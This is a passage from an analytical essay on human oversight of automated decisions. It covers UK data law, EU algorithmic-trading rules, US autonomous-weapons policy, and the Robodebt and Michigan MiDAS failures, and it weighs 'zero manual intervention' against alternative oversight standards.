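The UK kept its own copy of Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when new articles under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force. The law firm Freshfields describes the old article as largely prohibiting solely automated decisions. An organisation may now automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

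The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. To automate those fully, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. A benefits office could therefore more easily automate a claim that depends only on income than one that depends on a disability.

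Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO looks at whether a person has real influence over the decision before the organisation applies it, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO explains its interpretation more fully in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on which it consulted until the end of May.

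A notification after the decision doesn't meet this test by itself. If the benefits software refuses a claim and an officer receives a message five minutes later, the officer had no part in the decision and couldn't influence it before it took effect. The structure of the Act supports this reading. An organisation owes people information and human intervention as safeguards because a decision was solely automated, so providing them can't make the decision a human one. The Act also lets police forces omit the safeguards in some cases, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. That reconsideration is separate from the original decision.

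Having a person act before the decision isn't always enough either. Under the hold described earlier, the duty manager has to release 6,000 claims before any payment goes out. A manager who spent all eight hours on them would have 4.8 seconds for each. A manager who releases the whole run with one click authorises the service to continue, but it is hard to call that meaningful involvement in the refusal of one woman's claim.

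It is less clear whether a veto window that nobody uses counts as human involvement. The officer could have influenced the decision, which is part of what the ICO looks for, but nobody was involved in taking it. The Act is more lenient towards the intelligence services, whose decisions it treats as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" them. A decision with an unused veto window would therefore probably not count as entirely automated.

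The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objects that the ICO's guidance is too narrow because it covers only consequential decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The legal safeguards have the same limit, which can produce perverse results in degraded conditions. If a caseworker spends ten minutes on the woman's claim but consults the same outdated salary, the refusal is just as wrong, but the woman loses the specific right to demand human intervention because the caseworker was meaningfully involved. She would have to rely on ordinary benefit appeals or other data protection rights.

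### Trading programs and weapons

Nobody can approve every order from a fast trading program. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the European Commission adopted in 2016, therefore relies on monitoring, an emergency power to intervene, and automatic stops.

The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must have a process for acting on them as soon as possible. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. Compliance staff must have access to this functionality or be in contact with someone who does.

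The automatic stops matter more when losses build up quickly. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would cost about $0.8 million before anyone had read the alert. The kill function can't reverse trades that have already gone through, so the regulation also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, which block an excessive order before it leaves the firm. If the firm wants to send a blocked order anyway, its risk function must check the request and a designated person must authorise it.

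After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must also disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. If nobody responds, trading stays off. No other provision in the seven rules deals as clearly with a failure to respond. However, the firm chooses the number, and a limit set too high would stop very little.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Commanders and operators may exercise that judgment before launch, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

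The directive's general policy requires a weapon to complete an engagement within time, area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that loses its communications link could therefore continue under this rule if it keeps within those limits. Otherwise it must end the engagement, because it can't obtain the operator's input.

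The previous version, from 2012, dealt with lost links more directly. It said that semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, must not select and engage new targets by themselves if they were on unmanned platforms and communications were degraded or lost. The policy section of its 2023 replacement doesn't repeat this rule. Part of the protection remains, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from a special senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. A weapon designed to choose its own targets whenever its link failed would not be exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the current definition of a failure still includes degraded communications, and the directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

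A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it on 24 July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text remains in force.

### What the rules assume about overseers

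Rules that require only that people have the power to intervene depend on those people being able and willing to use it. In a September 2025 analysis, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes how they may be unable or unwilling to do so even when the formal arrangements look adequate. The EDPS presents the analysis as practical, not as legal interpretation.

Overseers do not always have the authority to change an automated decision. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, but they had heavy workloads, little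 training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. On paper, the Polish system would have come close to meeting a rule that overseers must be able to override the output.

Overseers also need a reason to intervene. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many issued them without a proper review because managers set volume targets.

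The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its argument, so they can't show how often oversight fails. It also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. The competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires would not have corrected that.

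Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret the machine's output, but explaining the output does not reliably help them do so. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations did more harm when they came with easily understood explanations.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer doubts about a system by pointing to the person who reviews it. The agency and its supplier then avoid justifying the system itself, and much of the responsibility moves to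 front-line staff.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and a democratic body should have to approve it before the agency may use the algorithm. The EDPS similarly warns that relying on people as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems, and it recommends institutional review before deployment and bans on systems that violate fundamental rights.

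Considerable evidence supports the claim that people often fail as overseers, though more of it comes from some kinds of task than others. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without the oversight rule. The agency might have dropped the algorithm or used it with no human check. Approval beforehand also has limits in degraded conditions. A panel could have approved the benefits software on good evidence from normal days without ever considering a stale file.

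Defenders of oversight rules can argue that a right to human review still protects individuals when a system's data is faulty. This argument is strongest when the person affected requests the review, because they have information that a routine overseer lacks. For example, a woman who has lost her job knows that the salary on file is out of date and can send proof. A reviewer who reads it no longer has to rely on the system's faulty data.

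Review on request also takes far less staff time than checking every claim. Suppose 200 of the 480 wrong decisions on the bad morning are refusals. If half of those claimants ask for a review, along with 300 people whom the software refused correctly, there are 400 reviews to do. At ten minutes each, 20 caseworkers could finish them in under three and a half hours. Reviewing all 6,000 claims would take the same caseworkers 50 hours.

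That reply doesn't answer Green's objection to using review as a reason to adopt a bad system, but an agency can justify its software beforehand and give people a right to challenge its decisions afterwards. Some people won't use that right. In the example, 100 claimants with wrong refusals never ask, perhaps because they don't know they can or assume the office is right, and the man who was overpaid has little reason to complain. A notification after the decision helps if it goes to the claimant, because people can't challenge a decision they haven't heard about. If the office also counts successful challenges by date, a cluster from one morning could lead staff to the stale file, and they could then correct the other claims without waiting for complaints.

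## Whether zero manual intervention is an adequate standard

Rights to human review are based on the idea that someone should be available to correct the software. Under the opposite standard, zero manual intervention, a well-designed process, including its fallback, runs from start to finish without anyone acting. Whether this is a sensible aim depends first on what "zero" refers to.

### Three meanings of zero

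"Zero manual intervention" can mean that the system needs no intervention to reach a safe state, which is a claim about its design. It can also mean that no one intervened, which is a claim about the record, or that no one can intervene while the system is acting. Each imagined case below fits only one of these meanings.

| Case | Needed for a safe state? | Took place? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
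| A reactor that can cool itself loses power, and its operators start an extra pump anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| The benefits office pays out on the stale file and nobody notices | Yes | No | Yes |
| An airbag goes off by mistake on a motorway, and the driver steers to the hard shoulder | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Not while the airbag inflates |

If people can't act during some period, the record for that period will show no action. The driver in the last case still has to act a second later, so whether manual intervention is "zero" can depend on which moment is measured.

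The benefits office could truthfully report zero manual interventions on its worst morning of the year, because the phrase can simply mean that nobody intervened. It is a claim about safety only if it means that the system can reach a safe state after a fault without human help. Even then, the claim is incomplete until it specifies the fault, the safe state and how long the system can stay there.

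### The argument for the standard

Anyone who defends zero manual intervention as a standard has to defend four premises.

1. The fallback starts when it should.
2. Its action is safe in the degraded state.
3. People could not do better in the time available.
4. The organisation will find and correct whatever harm remains.

If all four are true, making the process wait for a person adds delay and human error without preventing anything. The best evidence for the first three comes from machines that control physical processes.

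### Starting at the right moment

The first premise is easiest to defend when the fault itself starts the response. A valve that needs electricity to stay shut opens when the power fails, with no threshold or software to go wrong.

Bad information rarely gives so clear a signal. Neither the stale income file nor the invalid answers sent to AWS's support site triggered a fallback. A person may notice something odd that no one wrote a check for, but may also miss it, as FirstEnergy's operators did, so this objection doesn't prove that adding a person would help.

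### Seventy-two hours without an operator

Makers of some nuclear reactors can support the second premise with unusually precise claims. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, and many older designs need powered pumps to remove it. The AP1000, made by the American company Westinghouse, uses passive safety systems, which rely on effects such as gravity and natural circulation. According to Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout*, the core stays cool for 72 hours without operator action, and a safe shutdown doesn't require AC power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database gives the same period for the "most limiting accidents", those that come closest to the design's safety limits.

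During the design's approval, a member of the public or an industry group objected that it relied too heavily on passive systems. The NRC (2006), the US nuclear regulator, disagreed, saying it had required tests to show that the new systems would perform as the safety analysis predicted. Such tests are much better evidence than years without incident, because they run the fallback under the conditions in which it has to work.

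The claim also covers only the first 72 hours. After that, the plant needs about 28 kilowatts of power, according to an interview in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). A small generator could supply that, but somebody has to use those three days to arrange one.

Decisions about people rarely have a safe state of this kind. Keeping a reactor core cool protects everyone who lives nearby, but any fallback at a benefits office leaves somebody worse off. Engineers can test whether a payment rule runs correctly, but they cannot determine by testing which loss the office should accept.

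### No time to ask

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US F-16 fighters supports the third premise. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. A pilot who has passed out in a hard turn can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly. The system waits until almost the last moment when it can still prevent a crash, so it seldom acts while the pilot still has time to. Pilots can override it, but it works without their intervention.

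Garmin's Autoland does a similar job in small aircraft when the pilot can't fly. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air had a cabin pressure problem at 23,000 feet. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the system activated automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver without injuries. People who are short of oxygen can lose their judgement without realising it, so a system that activated only when they asked for help might activate too late.

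Both pilots were conscious, however, and chose to monitor Autoland instead of disengaging it. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (ABC News, 2025) reports that they had no passengers. Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that the operator praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment". The number of logged interventions would be zero whether the pilots were watching carefully or unconscious. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can land a real aircraft in a real emergency, but weaker evidence that it would be safe with nobody able to correct it, because two people were there to take over.

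RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for medical regulation, argues that a machine learning robot for eye surgery may be safer without real-time human control, because the surgeon may not know enough about the robot's state to intervene usefully. It still calls for people to supervise the robot through continuous oversight and periodic reviews of patients' results.

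All these examples involve actions that have to be fast or very precise, but many decisions about people don't. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud, gave claimants at least ten days to answer a questionnaire, and in one case more than a year passed between the questionnaire and the finding, so an official had ample time to make a phone call. When a decision can wait that long, a defender of the third premise needs evidence that people would decide worse than the software.

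### Michigan's automated fraud findings

MiDAS also tests the fourth premise, that the organisation will find and correct the remaining harm. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to look for differences between the wages employers reported and what claimants had declared. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

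1. The software found a discrepancy, or a member of staff opened a case, and the software issued a questionnaire.
2. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they used electronic messages and 14 if they used paper.
3. If they didn't reply in time, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from claimants who said they hadn't meant to give false information.
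4. The software issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. One claimant faced a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The software could not determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency. In effect, it made a fraud finding by default when a letter was not answered in time. Some letters went to old addresses, and some electronic notices went to accounts that former claimants no longer checked, so people could be found to have committed fraud because they had not seen a notice.

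The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

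Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93%, from an early review of only some cases. People still cite that figure, but the later review covers far more cases.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The table therefore measures errors in accusing people of fraud, and the error rate for overpayments was lower.

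The difference of 41 percentage points may reflect different kinds of cases in the two groups rather than the benefit of human involvement. Suppose 90% of findings against people who never replied were wrong, compared with 30% for people who did. If non-repliers made up 92% of the computer's cases and 23% of the investigators' cases, the error rates would be about 85% and 44% even if the investigators had prevented no errors. These shares are invented, and the agency's summary doesn't give the real ones. Investigators plausibly prevented some errors, but the table can't show how many.

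Involving a person was far from enough. Staff could apply the same rules as the software. In one plaintiff's file, employees' names appear beside nearly every step, yet the agency sent her questionnaire to an old address and did not resend it after she gave a new one. She later won her appeal.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter to conclude that they had worked in a week for which they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who applied the rule correctly would have made the same error. Another 22.5% depended on information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant or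 that arrived after its decision. A person with time to make enquiries might have prevented many of those reversals.

Consultants had recommended a different design, in which the software would propose a decision and an examiner would review it. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have made a wrong accusation easier to accept than to reject.

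The agency eventually corrected many findings. It turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. Outsiders did much to expose the problem, including claimants who sued and a member of Congress who called for a full review. A separate class action went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, in 2019 and 2022, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people was approved in January 2024, after claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In the federal case, the agency's supervisors won on appeal in 2023 because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*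 (2023).

### Robodebt and the wrong rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme also used averaging. Benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system divided that total evenly over the period the employer had entered unless the recipient supplied better information.

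Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. If the employer recorded the job as lasting the whole year, averaging assigns an income of A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The system then finds an overpayment in the 13 fortnights without work, although the person reported all their income correctly.

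Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme was meant to reduce human involvement in the department, and preferably remove it. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online process (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts.

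The lack of human involvement doesn't fully explain the failure. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which employees handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise debts when recipients didn't respond. Having a person do the averaging didn't make it lawful. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not by themselves establish a debt.

The old investigations, however, would have found many of the errors, because officers looked for evidence from outside the data match. Removing that work left no evidence to check the averaging rule's results against, and let the department apply the rule about fifty times as fast. Both the rule and the missing investigation were at fault, but the rule was the more basic problem, so bringing officers back to approve averaged debts would not have fixed the scheme.

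Robodebt transferred much of its manual work to recipients, who had to find payslips up to five years old, even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. When the online system failed, the department also brought in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. An organisation that counts only its own employees' actions will miss work it has passed to the public.

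The scheme is especially strong evidence against the fourth premise because people repeatedly found the error. Members of a tribunal set aside individual debts, ruling that averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. Correcting a decision therefore isn't enough if nobody has to examine the rule that produced it.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, and the court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the second sum. Some won't receive an individually assessed payment until at least mid-2028. Money can't undo all the harm, as the commission also describes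 people driven to despair by the demands and press reports of a suicide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Unlike an approval button, these measures address the rule as well as the individual decision.

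### What a clean record proves

Suppose a share p of all decisions are wrong and staff check n decisions chosen at random. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if 300 checks find no errors, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

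The checks have to be independent of each other and of the system's own data. The limit rises if reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 70%, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 1.4%.

The number of interventions depends on how many errors occur, how many of those someone notices, and how often that person can act. If nobody checks the decisions, the count will be zero whether 1% or 85% of them are wrong, so it cannot be used to put an upper limit on the error rate.

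A lack of complaints can be just as misleading. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, only about 7% of all the cases that were either resolved on appeal or reviewed. The agency reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, though a manager might have taken the low number of appeals to mean that most people accepted the findings. Organisations can also reduce complaints by making themselves harder to contact. The compliance team's phone number was deliberately left out of the Robodebt letters to push people online.

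Checks on normal days can't establish how a system behaves when conditions are bad. To estimate how often rare faults occur, the office has to count days instead of claims. If the files fail independently, a year without a stale file shows with 95% confidence only that the average is below about three a year. Even a very low error rate per case can leave a serious risk. NATS processed 15 million flight plans before its 2023 failure, which would have supported an upper limit on the error rate of one in five million, but a single plan stopped automatic processing.

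Fallbacks need their own performance record because normal operation doesn't exercise them. With very few trials, the 3/n shortcut is too inaccurate, and the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Autoland's first emergency landing, taken alone, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. Ten successes in ten emergencies would reduce the limit to 26%. Tests before certification provide further evidence, but one successful emergency landing adds very little to it.

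### Five alternative standards

The benefits office could adopt standards that specify what the system and its staff must achieve, instead of counting interventions. The table lists five such standards and their costs, using the invented figures from earlier where they apply.

| Standard | At the benefits office | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No action needed for the first safe response | If the date check fails, the software refuses nobody and pays the day's claims provisionally | More overpayments |
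| A named person's approval to continue past a time limit | A manager must approve a second day of provisional payments | An on-call rota with deputies, and delay if nobody answers |
| Sampled review | Staff compare 30 random claims a day with payslips | About £110,000 a year |
| Reversibility | The office imposes no penalties and recovers no money until staff have rechecked the claim | Slower recovery, and some money lost |
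| Proof by drill | Staff practise the fallback for two days a year | About £19,000 a year in staff time |

The first standard preserves the useful part of zero intervention. If the 480 wrong decisions on the morning with stale data were 200 refusals costing £3,000 each and 280 overpayments costing £200 each, the total loss would be £656,000. Paying everyone provisionally would eliminate the wrong refusals, but the software would also pay people it would have refused correctly. If there were 800 of them, the office would make 1,080 overpayments, costing £216,000. Holding all 6,000 claims for a day would cost £300,000 in delay alone.

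Provisional payment is therefore the cheapest of the three, but the result depends on how many people the software would have correctly refused. If there were more than about 1,200, a one-day hold would cost less. People might also submit false claims if they learned that the office pays everyone when its data fail. The office would need to know these numbers before it called its fallback safe.

Each further day would cost roughly another £216,000, which is a good reason to require a person's approval after the first day. The manager can find out when the right file will arrive and whether a hold would now be better. If neither the manager nor a deputy answers, the office could keep paying existing claimants, whose entitlement it has already checked, and hold new claims.

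Requiring a named person to approve a rule does little to prevent a bad one. A minister agreed to develop Robodebt, and the Cabinet approved it. Reviewing a sample of cases would have been more useful if reviewers had obtained payslips and compared them with the averaged incomes. They could have found the problem in the first few hundred cases, although managers would still have had to act on it.

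The earlier scheme of checking a sample of 100 claims a day costs £1,000 a day, or £365,000 a year. If it prevents one loss of £300,000 a year, it costs more than it saves. It is worth the cost only if such faults occur more often than once every 300 days, last for more than a day, or cause harm not counted in the £300,000.

A smaller sample may suit the office better. If the office checks 30 claims a day and investigates whenever it finds two or more errors, it will catch about 70% of mornings with an 8% error rate. On the same assumptions, this would save about £210,000 a year, but it would also cause about 13 false alarms a year at the normal error rate of 1%.

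Errors that get through do less damage if they can be reversed. This would have mattered in Michigan, where the state took tax refunds and wages on the basis of unanswered questionnaires. But even if the office can reverse a payment in its accounts, a claimant who has spent the money on rent may be unable to return it. The office would have to tell people that a payment is provisional, charge no penalty for its own mistake and recover the money slowly. It should also pay any claimant it has underpaid without waiting for them to ask.

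Staff could test these arrangements with two drills a year. In each, they would put a month-old file into a copy of the system, check that the software changes mode, and then decide claims from payslips for a day. One of the two drills should take place on a public holiday, with no warning to the manager who has to approve the second day. If 20 caseworkers each spend eight hours on each drill, the two drills take 320 hours and cost £19,200 at the earlier rate of £10 for a ten-minute review. Ten successful drills would take five years and still allow a failure rate of up to 26%, so drills are better at finding broken steps than at proving reliability.
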